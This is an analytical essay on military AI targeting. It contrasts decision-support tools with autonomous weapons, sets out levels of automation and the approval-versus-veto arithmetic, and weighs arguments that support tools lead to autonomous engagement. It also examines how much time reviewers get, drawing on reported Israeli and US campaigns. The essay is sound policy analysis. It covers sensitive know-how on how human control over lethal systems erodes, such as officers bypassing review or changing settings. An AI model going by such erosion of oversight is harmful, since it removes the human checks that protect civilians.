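# From AI Targeting Support to Autonomous Engagement

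## What separates a system that recommends targets from a weapon that engages them?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in targeting, the work of choosing what to attack and then attacking it. Most of this AI is decision support, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets (uses force against them) without further human intervention. People disagree about whether the use of decision support will lead to autonomous weapons. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what separates the two, and the separation is less clear than these definitions suggest.

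*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support back to the 1970s, when programs relied on intricate decision trees. With machine learning, developers train a model to find patterns in large amounts of data instead of writing rules by hand. The result may be an image model that spots tanks in live video, a model that sorts phone calls and radio traffic, or a large language model that drafts a briefing. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes between describing a situation, forecasting what will happen next and recommending what to do. A single product may do one of these jobs or all of them.

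An autonomous weapon system needs a target profile, a description of the target in terms its sensors can match, but it does not need AI. Some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons because they go off without anyone choosing the particular victim. Governments worry mostly about newer designs that would use machine learning to work in open, changing surroundings and attack individual people.

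### The targeting cycle

Military doctrine treats targeting as a cycle. The details vary between countries, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions into four phases:

1. Commanders set the overall goals.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up target lists and pick suitable means of attack.
3. Forces carry out the mission, which means finding the target and attacking it.
4. Staff assess the result.

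In practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another. Force is used in phase 3, but the decision to use it may have begun in phase 1 or 2.

Support tools are used in most phases of the cycle, whereas an autonomous weapon operates only in phase 3. In phase 2, support tools nominate and rank targets, for instance by flagging a person whose daily movements resemble those of existing suspects. In phase 3, they help to track targets. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person is at a given place. In phase 4, they help to estimate the damage. They could still do little in phase 1 in mid-2025, when Blanchard and Bruun judged AI support for high-level aims to be more an aspiration than a reality.

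The two systems also differ in how the targeting decision is made, which matters more than this difference in scope. In Blanchard and Bruun's terms, an autonomous weapon *executes* targeting decisions, while a support system *facilitates* them. People who use an autonomous weapon decide beforehand, in general terms, what type of object it may attack, in what area and during what hours. The weapon applies that general decision to a particular target when its sensors find a match. With a support system, a person makes the decision about each particular target, using information that software has filtered.

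An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one will attack it unless something stops the attack. If a targeting support system makes the same error, someone has to believe it and act on it before it does any harm. The protection this extra step gives depends on the person who takes it.

Armed forces also want the two kinds of system for different reasons. Autonomous weapons are expected to provide reach, persistence and speed, and they can keep working where an enemy has cut the radio link. Support systems are expected to help people make better decisions faster, mainly by processing more data than analysts could read.

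### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand describes the human's role in relation to a "loop", the sequence from sensing to firing. With a human *in the loop*, nothing fires until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine fires unless a person stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine fires and nobody can intervene.

These phrases are not legal terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that international forums had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon as of March 2026. The United States defines autonomous weapon systems for its own forces in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy usually called Directive 3000.09. That definition is close to the one above and includes weapons that an operator supervises, so a weapon can have a human on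 the loop and still count as autonomous. The operator may be able to stop the weapon, but it can select and engage a target if the operator does not intervene.

The American equivalent of "in the loop" is the semi-autonomous weapon system, which the Department of Defense defines as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Only the choice of target has to remain with the operator. The system may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact. A "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself after launch, counts as semi-autonomous.

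The person's choice of target has to be fairly specific. A particular formation of tanks counts as a target group, but a particular model of tank does not. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous under the American definition, even if a person chose the model carefully.

The Department of Defense applies the directive only to weapon systems, so a recommendation tool on its own falls outside this scheme. On a plain reading, a program that displays a target list at headquarters is neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous in the directive's sense, because it isn't a weapon.

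### Ten levels of automation

Three positions around a loop make a coarse measure. A finer one came out of work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, and set out ten levels of automation. In the simplified form that later writers usually copy, the levels run like this:

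1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries out the suggestion.
7. It acts, and then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
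10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that a single number is too crude to describe how automated a whole system is. They separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree. A targeting tool might gather and analyse information with hardly any human help and offer a short list of actions, but leave a crew to aim and fire the gun. Saying that an army has "highly automated" its targeting is therefore not very informative without saying which of the four functions it has automated.

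*Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapted this line of research into five levels for weapons. At level one, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level two, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At level three, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At level four, the program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At level five, the program attacks without human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reworded level four so that the program selects and engages targets while a human supervisor can override it and abort the attack. They also proposed that the level required by law should vary with each use of a weapon, depending on factors such as where the weapon will operate and how it will perform its task.

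Approval and veto are adjacent levels on both Sharkey's scale and the original one because the systems that implement them can be nearly identical. Suppose a program connected to a launcher detects and classifies an object, shows it to an operator with a proposed attack, and starts a 30-second clock. The sensors, classifier, screen and launcher connection are the same whether the operator must approve the attack or may only veto it. The outcome is also the same if the operator answers in time. The only difference is the instruction for when the clock runs out without an answer, which has the program drop the proposal under approval and fire under veto.

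A small change in the code can still be a large change in effect, and some made-up numbers give a feel for how large. Say that the object is really a civilian truck. The operator responds in time with probability *p* and, having responded, has caught the mistake with probability *q*. Under approval, the program attacks the truck only if the operator responds and misses the mistake:

P(attack under approval) = *p*(1 − *q*)

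Under veto, it attacks unless the operator responds *and* catches the mistake:

P(attack under veto) = 1 − *pq*

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, the chance of a wrongful attack is 18% under approval and 28% under veto. If the operator is busy and *p* falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 10% under approval but rises to 60% under veto. The gap is always 1 − *p*, the chance that the operator stays silent. An overloaded operator lets real targets get away under approval, but lets wrongful attacks go ahead under veto.

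The harder engineering comes one step earlier, between levels 4 and 5 of the original scale. A program that only suggests a target needs no connection to any weapon, because someone reads the suggestion and passes an order to a crew. Before a program can act on approval, someone has to link it to fire control, the equipment and software that turn a decision to attack into aiming data and a firing command. Once that link exists, switching from requiring a person's approval to letting a person veto the attack may technically take little more than a change of settings.

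### One launcher, two systems

In a hypothetical case, rockets fired from a wooded valley keep landing on a town, and the commander of a nearby brigade decides to stop the attacks. This decision is phase 1 of the targeting cycle, and a person makes it whether the brigade has a system that recommends targets or a weapon that engages them.

Suppose first that it owns a support system. In phase 2, software combines radar tracks of the rockets with drone video and intercepted radio traffic. It marks a shape under some trees as a probable rocket launcher, places it third on a list of twelve and suggests attacking it with artillery. The list determines what the staff will look at first and, less visibly, what they may never look at. An analyst opens the entry, studies the video and checks for civilians nearby. The commander takes legal advice and decides to attack the vehicle. In phase 3, the software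 follows the vehicle in case it moves, an officer gives the order and a gun crew fires. In phase 4, an image model compares pictures from before and after and estimates the damage, and a person decides whether to fire again.

Now suppose the brigade instead has an autonomous weapon, a loitering munition, which is a small drone with a warhead that circles while it searches. In phase 2 the staff choose a target profile (launchers of a certain model), a stretch of the valley and a time limit of, say, 40 minutes, but they never choose this particular vehicle. They also have to judge in advance whether it would be lawful to attack whatever fits the profile in that place during that time. The commander authorises the launch, which is the last decision anyone has to make before the explosion. In phase 3 the munition's camera picks up the shape under the trees, its software matches the shape to the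 profile, and the munition dives. Phase 4 may go as before.

If the shape is a logging truck rather than a launcher, the analyst using the support system may notice the mistake. The staff using the munition can only consider, before launch, how many logging trucks use the valley and how well the software tells them from launchers.

The munition's category can change even if its airframe, camera and most of its software stay the same. If an operator can watch its live video and press a button to call off the dive, it remains autonomous under the American definition, with a human on the loop. It becomes semi-autonomous if the operator must first pick out the particular launcher on the video and the munition only steers itself down to it.

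Blanchard and Bruun argue more generally that what a system does can depend on its configuration, rules of engagement and operational command, as well as on properties its designers built in. Their example is the American Patriot air defence system, which has both a manual and an automatic firing mode. In the invented valley, configuration would be the setting that makes the munition wait for an operator's confirmation. Rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force, might permit firing without confirmation only against launchers that have just fired. The command arrangements would determine who may change the setting, and whether the munition should carry on or turn back when it loses its radio link.

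Classifying a system from its specifications alone is therefore risky. Blanchard and Bruun suggest looking at when and how people interact with it, whether it is connected to a weapon, and who has to authorise what. The Department of Defense goes by intended use, and for its approval process it counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous.

The finding applies mostly to phase 3, where a support tool and an autonomous weapon can do nearly the same job. A program that compiles target lists at headquarters days before an attack cannot become a weapon through a change of settings alone, because it is not connected to one.

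## What are the cases for reassurance and for alarm?

A common warning about military AI is of a "flash war", in which two sides' autonomous weapons react to each other and the fighting escalates before people can intervene. The term recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading sent American share prices down and most of the way back up in about half an hour. Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018), has a part titled "Flash War". *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, includes the danger of rapid escalation among the reasons for governments to legislate against lethal autonomous weapons.

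The scenario requires weapons that fire without waiting for approval, and sceptics reply that most of the AI in service doesn't fire anything. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) calls the attention to autonomous weapons exaggerated and examines how armed forces have used AI. In Liverpool in 2020, the British Army used data to direct mass COVID testing. In 2022, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to process data and help Ukraine's forces find Russian targets, many of which came under artillery or rocket fire soon afterwards.

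People who agree that militaries use AI mainly in support roles draw opposite conclusions from this. The reassurance argument is that this pattern shows militaries leave decisions on force to humans and will continue to do so. The on-ramp argument is that AI targeting support makes the later step to autonomous engagement small and likely. Autonomous engagement means using force against a particular target that no person has individually approved.

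### Prediction and judgement

The strongest theoretical case for reassurance comes from economics. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and that cheaper prediction makes human judgement more valuable. They set out this reasoning in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They say a decision takes data, a prediction, a judgement and an action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data at hand, which includes both recognising a tank in a photograph and forecasting where the tank will go. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Because prediction and judgement are complements, cheaper prediction increases demand for judgement, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter.

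A toy calculation separates them. Suppose software estimates a probability *p* that a truck carries ammunition. Hitting an ammunition truck brings a gain *B*, and hitting a civilian truck brings a loss *C*. On this crude reckoning, an attack is worthwhile only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

*p* has to exceed 90% if the loss is nine times as large as the gain, and 99% if it is ninety-nine times as large. Better software gives a better estimate of *p*, but training it on pictures of trucks will not produce *B* or *C*. A person has to supply those values for each estimate, and a headquarters may receive a thousand estimates a day.

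Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined judgement | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

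Goldfarb and Lindsay expect few combat tasks to fall in the top left cell, because combat data are unreliable and an enemy who learns what the software looks for will change behaviour or poison the data. They also point out that machines took over much of the moving and shooting, and later much of the information collection, and each time armies needed more human work elsewhere, such as in larger headquarters. Lindsay (2023) adds that armies that adopt AI are likely to build more formal procedure around it, sometimes until administration becomes too complex to manage.

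King looks at what militaries want from AI, and reads American and British defence strategies as valuing data most because it lets commanders understand the battlefield and find targets. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected many wartime uses of AI to complement people rather than replace them. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, arguing that AI changed how human judgement worked there but that judgement remained central to targeting.

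Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge a gap in their economic argument. If people can specify a judgement precisely in advance, a machine can apply it to any number of cases. In the toy calculation, once a commander fixes *B* and *C* for every truck in an area, software can make the remaining decision instantly by comparing *p* with a threshold. The target profile, search area and time limit of a loitering munition work in much the same way. The argument therefore gives better grounds for expecting human approval in a crowded city, where the value of an attack depends on who is nearby, than over open water, where American warships have for decades carried guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically.

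The argument is also about what machines do well, which is not quite the same as what armies will let them do. A careful army would take the targeting errors in the top right cell of the table as a warning, but an army that is losing may accept the risk.

King's evidence has a similar limit. King answers forecasts of drone swarms with the philosopher David Hume's point that past regularities cannot guarantee future ones, and concludes that scholars should study what armies have done. But that caution applies equally to a forecast that armies will keep people in charge. King expects autonomous weapons to become more important. His 2025 book, *AI, Automation, and War*, more boldly holds that AI will not replace human commanders and combatants, and that the military will go on using it to process data.

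### The on-ramp argument in five premises

The rival argument is a chain:

1. Software recommends targets faster than people can examine them properly.
2. Reviewers come to accept the recommendations with little scrutiny.
3. Armed forces connect the software to weapons.
4. Human approval becomes the slowest step between finding a target and firing at it.
5. Competition with a fast opponent leads armed forces to drop the approval.

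Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, state nearly the whole chain. They compare officers who approve AI recommendations to two women in the sitcom *I Love Lucy* who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, the women hide the chocolates they can't wrap in their mouths, pockets and hats. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster.

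Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to improvise too. Some will bundle many recommendations into a single approval. Others will skip the review procedure and trust the machine, or change its settings without permission so that it handles more decisions by itself. In each case the officers formally remain in the loop, but control passes to the software. Hill and Gerras largely assume the connection to weapons, because they picture a war already full of networked sensors and uncrewed shooters. They conclude that AI systems able to kill without human intervention are "probably inevitable".

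They are not wholly alarmed by this, and suggest that a machine designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person using AI designed only for decision support. The on-ramp argument is a forecast that decision support will lead to autonomous engagement, and someone can accept it without thinking that autonomous engagement is worse.

Similar forecasts are older than the current software. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001), a retired US Army officer, expected weapons so fast, small and numerous that people could no longer direct a battle. He wrote, in a line that Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes, that robotic platforms were leading "where we may not want to go, but probably are unable to avoid". In this forecast, the speed and number of weapons are enough to end human control, even if nobody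 trusts a machine too much.

*Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (Anderson and Waxman, 2012) describes a more gradual route. Its example is a small armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers in a city with snipers. At first the robot looks for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. The next version attacks unless the operator vetoes it. When the designers realize that an enemy could jam or hack the radio link, they cut it and leave the robot to its own programming. Each change solves a practical problem, and nobody ever has to decide in general that machines should choose whom to kill.

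They also thought another country would probably build and sell an autonomous weapon that took no account of nearby civilians, and that the United States would have to find ways to counter a weapon it would not itself deploy. Yet in 2012, they noted, nearly one in three US Air Force aircraft was remotely piloted, but a person still fired every weapon in real time, and they knew of no plans to change that. They thought treaties banning autonomous weapons were unworkable, but Anderson and Waxman wrote in a later version that sensible regulation was possible and desirable.

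In a study for PAX, Slijper judged that loitering munitions such as the Turkish Kargu and the Israeli Mini Harpy risked crossing the line into lethal autonomous weapons. PAX also approached 50 arms producers and rated 30 of them "high concern", 16 "medium concern" and four "best practice". A company could be rated "high concern" if it worked on relevant technology and failed to give a meaningful answer, so the ratings reflect non-response as well as intentions.

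The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported in the same year that designers of new US weapons still required a person to approve the use of lethal force, but that removing this requirement would take "only minor modifications". Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asked when the human becomes an impediment in a war fought at machine speed. He also said he knew of nobody in the military who was trying to remove people entirely from lethal decisions.

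The older forecasts, from Adams to PAX, start from a weapon, either a robot with a gun or a munition that already guides itself. Software that compiles a target list is not a weapon, so all of these forecasts could come true without any support tool becoming one. The on-ramp argument includes the further claim that the target list is itself an early step toward autonomous engagement.

### How one step could lead to the next

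That claim holds only if some mechanism leads an army from the early step to the later one. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh, describes such mechanisms in laws and court decisions. Three of them also apply well to weapons.

One step may make the next easier. A government that registers guns can later confiscate them more easily because it knows who owns them. Linking targeting software to fire control has a similar effect, because the change of settings that may follow, to allow autonomous engagement, is easy to make. Records of past approvals can make that change easier still, since developers can use them to train the software and to show how often it agreed with people.

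A step may also change attitudes, because people tend to treat whatever is already lawful or customary as acceptable. An officer who has approved thousands of recommendations and heard of few mistakes may start to regard approval as paperwork out of habit, even if the system is not connected to a weapon.

Finally, a step may set a precedent, making similar cases hard to refuse. Automatic guns that defend ships are an obvious candidate. Rear Admiral David Hahn, who then ran the US Navy's research office, told the Center for Public Integrity that newer AI was "just a different form" of the Navy's long reliance on machines. It isn't hard to explain why a missile heading for a ship differs from a truck on a road, but anyone who wants to resist the precedent has to make that kind of distinction each time.

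The five premises depend on one another to different degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that software recommends 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes 20 minutes. A headquarters would then need 20 reviewers working without a break. With only five, each target would get five minutes. But the headquarters could also find more reviewers or ignore the lowest-ranked recommendations, so high volume alone does not make poor review inevitable. Deference does not require high volume either, because a reviewer with plenty of time may still trust the software too much.

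Approval can hardly become the slowest step until the software is connected to a weapon. If an officer still has to telephone a gun crew that needs several minutes to aim, cutting 20 seconds from the approval gains little. Competition will push militaries to remove the approval only if the faster side wins. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, disputes that speed brings this advantage. It argues that the advantage comes from systems that preserve responsibility and expose uncertainty, not from replacing military judgement with faster computation.

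Reviewers' deference to AI recommendations could either delay or hasten the end of human approval. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation within seconds barely slows anything down, so an army has less military reason to abolish approval. It might settle for years on nominal approval, in which the approver lacks the time, information or freedom to judge. (Whether nominal approval differs from autonomy in substance is a separate question.) But it is also difficult to justify keeping a reviewer who adds a delay and no judgement when somebody proposes to save the delay. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much a few seconds matter, which is a great deal against an incoming missile and very little against a building.

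Replacing approval with a veto would be an intermediate step, and its value is in doubt. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that this kind of supervision fails in realistic conditions because people have little time to decide and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants.

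A chain of five premises is also fragile. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That figure would cover only this route to autonomous engagement, and there are others. In Anderson and Waxman's story of the jammed robot, designers remove the operator because the radio link is vulnerable, even if the operator is alert, unhurried and quick. Armies could field many autonomous weapons for that reason even if the on-ramp argument is wrong about targeting support.

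### Support systems as a danger in themselves

Some researchers accept King's description of how armies use AI but find nothing reassuring in it. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue that the focus on autonomous weapons has overshadowed other uses of AI that may prove more influential. They are wary even of the word "support" because it presupposes that the software helps. They find that the software seems to have diminished the human role in some reported uses.

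The harms they have in mind can occur without any further step toward autonomy. If a tool recommends striking a civilian's home and an officer approves after a glance, the officer's involvement does not make the people inside any safer. Nadibaidze stresses in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that the presence of a human does not guarantee judgement suited to the situation. She quotes the political scientist Charli Carpenter's worry that AI will make human decision-making "too robotic".

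Approval also cannot correct for what the software leaves out. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts two failures. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In what the article calls the triage trap, AI-enabled workflows narrow the choice before the commander knows there was one, so even a sceptical commander has nothing to compare. This also makes prediction harder to separate from judgement. An essay published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, predicts that the line between machine analysis and human decision will blur, and a tool that filters what a commander sees has arguably crossed it already.

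King answers part of this by arguing that even deferring to AI is "a collective human choice" by commanders. Alnajar, in a review of King's book, accepts the sociological point but replies that choosing to defer is not exercising oversight. Jacobin's more hostile *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) contends that corporate software leaves just enough procedural "human control" to deflect responsibility. King's answer settles who is answerable for a strike, but it does not show that anyone examined the target.

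These critics object to calling support systems a "stage" because the word suggests that such tools matter only as a step toward autonomous weapons, which makes a treaty against those weapons look like a complete remedy. As Nadibaidze points out, decision support is not a formal topic in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, because in theory a person makes the decision. A treaty from those talks could therefore leave hasty, human-approved strikes unchanged.

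None of this contradicts the on-ramp argument, since support tools could do harm now and also lead to autonomous weapons later. The disagreement is mostly about where to direct attention, and some remedies address both concerns. For example, giving reviewers more time should reduce present mistakes and slow the growth of their habit of deferring to the tools.

### Observations that would tell the positions apart

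Some of the facts people cite most often cannot settle the dispute. The spread of support tools is consistent with every position. A growing number of autonomous weapons would count against the reassurance argument, but it would not show that targeting support had led to them.

A more revealing sign is how armies respond when AI recommends more targets than their staff can review. Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning implies that armies will hire more staff and train them better. The on-ramp argument implies that they will spend less time reviewing each target.

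Researchers can test deference by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many reviewers catch. If reviewers with realistic workloads caught nearly all of them, the on-ramp argument would lose its second premise, and critics of support systems would lose much of their case, though their complaint about omitted options would stand. If reviewers missed many errors even with ample time, the critics would be right regardless of what happened with autonomous weapons.

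The best evidence for the on-ramp argument would be a fielded weapon whose targeting software began as a recommendation tool, was later connected to fire control, and then went from requiring approval to allowing only a veto. A drone built from the start to keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio would support Anderson and Waxman's argument, but it would not show whether target lists lead to autonomous engagement.

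Another test is whether a government that relaxes its approval requirements during a war restores them afterwards. If it does, the case for reassurance is stronger. If the relaxed requirements become normal, attitudes or precedent have probably kept them in place, as one would expect from Volokh's analysis.

An army whose opponent lacks comparable weapons loses little by waiting for human approval, so its restraint is weak evidence of how armies behave under competition. The war in Ukraine, where both sides use many drones and jam each other's links, is therefore a harder test of restraint than the war in Gaza.

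## How much time do people have to review recommended targets?

A sailor on a warship has seconds to respond to an incoming missile because the missile is fast. An analyst approving an air strike on a house may also have only seconds, even though the house will not move. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) would call the sailor's shortage of time inherent, because it comes from events outside anyone's control, and the analyst's induced, because it comes from superiors who want people to keep pace with a machine.

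This distinction narrows the first premise of the on-ramp argument, that recommendations arrive faster than people can properly review them. Navies automated their defensive guns because missiles are fast, and they would have done so without software that recommends targets. The software can cause only the induced shortage of review time, which commanders could end by changing their orders.

Faster software may not help when time is inherently short, either. A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and supporters of AI in early warning hope that it will detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues answer that someone must then verify the alarm. Even a very accurate system can produce a rare false alarm, sometimes through an error that no person would make, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. If the software detected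 a launch four minutes sooner but verification took five minutes, leaders would have one minute less than before.

Many targets allow an intermediate amount of time for review. A mobile rocket launcher may drive off within minutes of firing. A barracks stays put, but reviewers still face a deadline if a commander wants to hit every barracks before the enemy disperses.

### The accounts from Gaza

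The best-known evidence of induced time pressure comes from investigations of Israeli targeting in Gaza that +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. Besides "Where's Daddy?", they described Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which lists people it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Anonymous sources said that automation had taken the Israeli military from 50 new targets a year to 100 a day. Aviv Kohavi, who led the military until 2023, publicly made the same comparison about the May 2021 war and added that forces attacked about half of the 100. Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase, but the software probably accounts for only part of it, because any army would look harder for targets during a few days of war than in an ordinary year.

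Amoroso and colleagues recount testimony from one source who compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. This is a fairly pure case of induced scarcity, because a reviewer who spends an hour on a doubtful target and then rejects it adds nothing to that count.

Another source said that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male. The investigation put Lavender's error rate at roughly 10%, and those marked in error included people with only a loose connection to militants or none. Confirming that a target was male would not show whether he had any link to an armed group.

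The officer who gave the 20-second figure to The Guardian also spoke of doing dozens of these checks a day. Sixty checks at that speed would take 20 minutes, so the number of targets alone can't explain such short reviews unless the officer had a great deal of other work. A source who defended the use of Lavender offered another reason: a junior militant did not justify much manpower and time. On that account, reviews were short partly because someone had decided that accuracy about low-ranking targets was not worth the effort.

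The Israeli military disputes much of this. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, notes that the April 2024 report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. In the official reply that The Cove quotes, the military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, rejected the published figures as baseless, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Time-stamped review logs would be much better evidence of how long reviews took than either the officers' accounts or directives about what analysts should do.

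Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice violated the legal duty to take precautions before an attack, but their conclusion depends on the testimony being accurate. The Cove argues that the exact numbers matter less, since an army using such systems needs a clear procedure whether its reviewers take 20 seconds or 200. The procedure is necessary in either case, but the time still matters, because a reviewer with 200 seconds might open a second source and compare it with the first, while 20 seconds would hardly be enough to read the entry.

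### The tempo in Iran

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, left a better public record of speed because US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced running totals. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing The Washington Post, attributes that pace partly to AI. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of the book *Project Maven* (2026), put the total at about 6,000 after ten days and 7,800 by late March. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she said it was above 12,000 by early April, which averages roughly 300 a day over about forty days.

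The first day was more than three times as busy as the average, as one would expect if planners had prepared a long target list before the war. Aircraft and missiles can work through such a list quickly with or without AI. Manson made a similar point to Hendrix, that the tempo "doesn't have to be because of AI". Software that finds targets probably mattered more later, when forces were looking for targets that moved or that nobody had listed in advance.

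A Central Command spokesperson described the role of AI in general terms, telling Manson that the command used AI tools to generate "points of interest". In an interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2026), Manson explained that this is military language for everything before a decision to target. The tools help work out a target's location, elevation and description but, on this account, don't decide what to shoot. Manson identified the main platform as the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software, built by Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also reports that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, through Maven. According to Bateman and Manson, Claude sped up the steps that lead to a decision but did not find targets in images.

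Central Command's commander said that AI had cut some processes from days and hours to seconds. We can't infer from this how long reviews took. If software finds a launcher in seconds instead of hours, staff could use the saved hours to check it, or to check hundreds of other launchers. Manson told Hendrix that judging the vetting would require the military to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target.

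GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson as saying in an interview that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. AI Directory's summary of Manson's book gives a rise from under 100 to about 5,000. The two accounts are compatible if "under 100" refers to an earlier stage of the work, but only the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 appears in the interview. The 5,000 figure is a measure of capacity, and is about seventeen times the average number of targets struck each day in Iran.

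The number of recommendations may grow further. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a planned tool built on software agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

### How long each target gets

The following calculation is an illustration, since the real number of reviewers is not public. Suppose that *R* reviewers each work *H* hours a day and share *N* targets equally. The time available for each target is

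*t* = *RH*/*N*

Ten reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift provide 120 hours of review time a day if nobody takes a break. The last column of the table shows how many reviewers it would take to give every target a 20-minute check.

| Targets a day | Time per target with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 minutes | 3 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 28 |
| 5,000 | 86 seconds | 139 |

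At the Iran campaign's average of 300 strikes a day, the same ten people would have 24 minutes for each target. That might be enough for many targets if they only had to review the ones that forces went on to strike. But they would also have to review the ones they rejected, and if a system recommends far more targets than the force can attack, they would spend review time on targets that nobody will strike.

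GZERO Media relays Manson's description of what fast review can look like. An army artillery targeter who had begun as a sceptic ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little view of why the machine had flagged them. (Whether people in that position still catch errors is a question for experiments on automation bias.)

Now suppose the ten reviewers spend 20 minutes on each target while the software recommends 1,000 a day. They finish 360 that day. Reviewing the other 640 would take the whole team more than 21 more hours, and another 1,000 recommendations will arrive the next day. A bridge will still be there when they review it, but a mobile launcher will probably have moved and may have fired again from somewhere else.

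When people debate whether review is worth the delay, the harm from this backlog is easier to document than the lives review saves. A commander can count the launchers that got away while their entries waited for review, and may know which of them later fired on friendly troops. Nobody can make a similar list of the families who are alive because a reviewer took 20 minutes, because most of the strikes that would have killed them never happened.

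Staff can clear the backlog by spending less time on each target or by approving targets in batches, as Hill and Gerras expected overloaded officers to do. They can also approve a whole category in advance, such as any launcher in a certain area that the software identifies with more than 95% confidence. If the software is connected to a weapon, this is autonomous engagement, because no person approves the particular launcher. A headquarters that already gives each launcher only 86 seconds may not see this as a large step. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

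### More reviewers and earlier checks

An army can give each target more review time by assigning more reviewers. The 139 reviewers in the table are not many for a large military, and Kohavi described Israel's targeting directorate as having hundreds of officers and soldiers. The arithmetic doesn't account for the difficulty of finding good reviewers, who may need to know the area, the language and the law. But an army that can't find enough of them can still set the software to recommend fewer targets.

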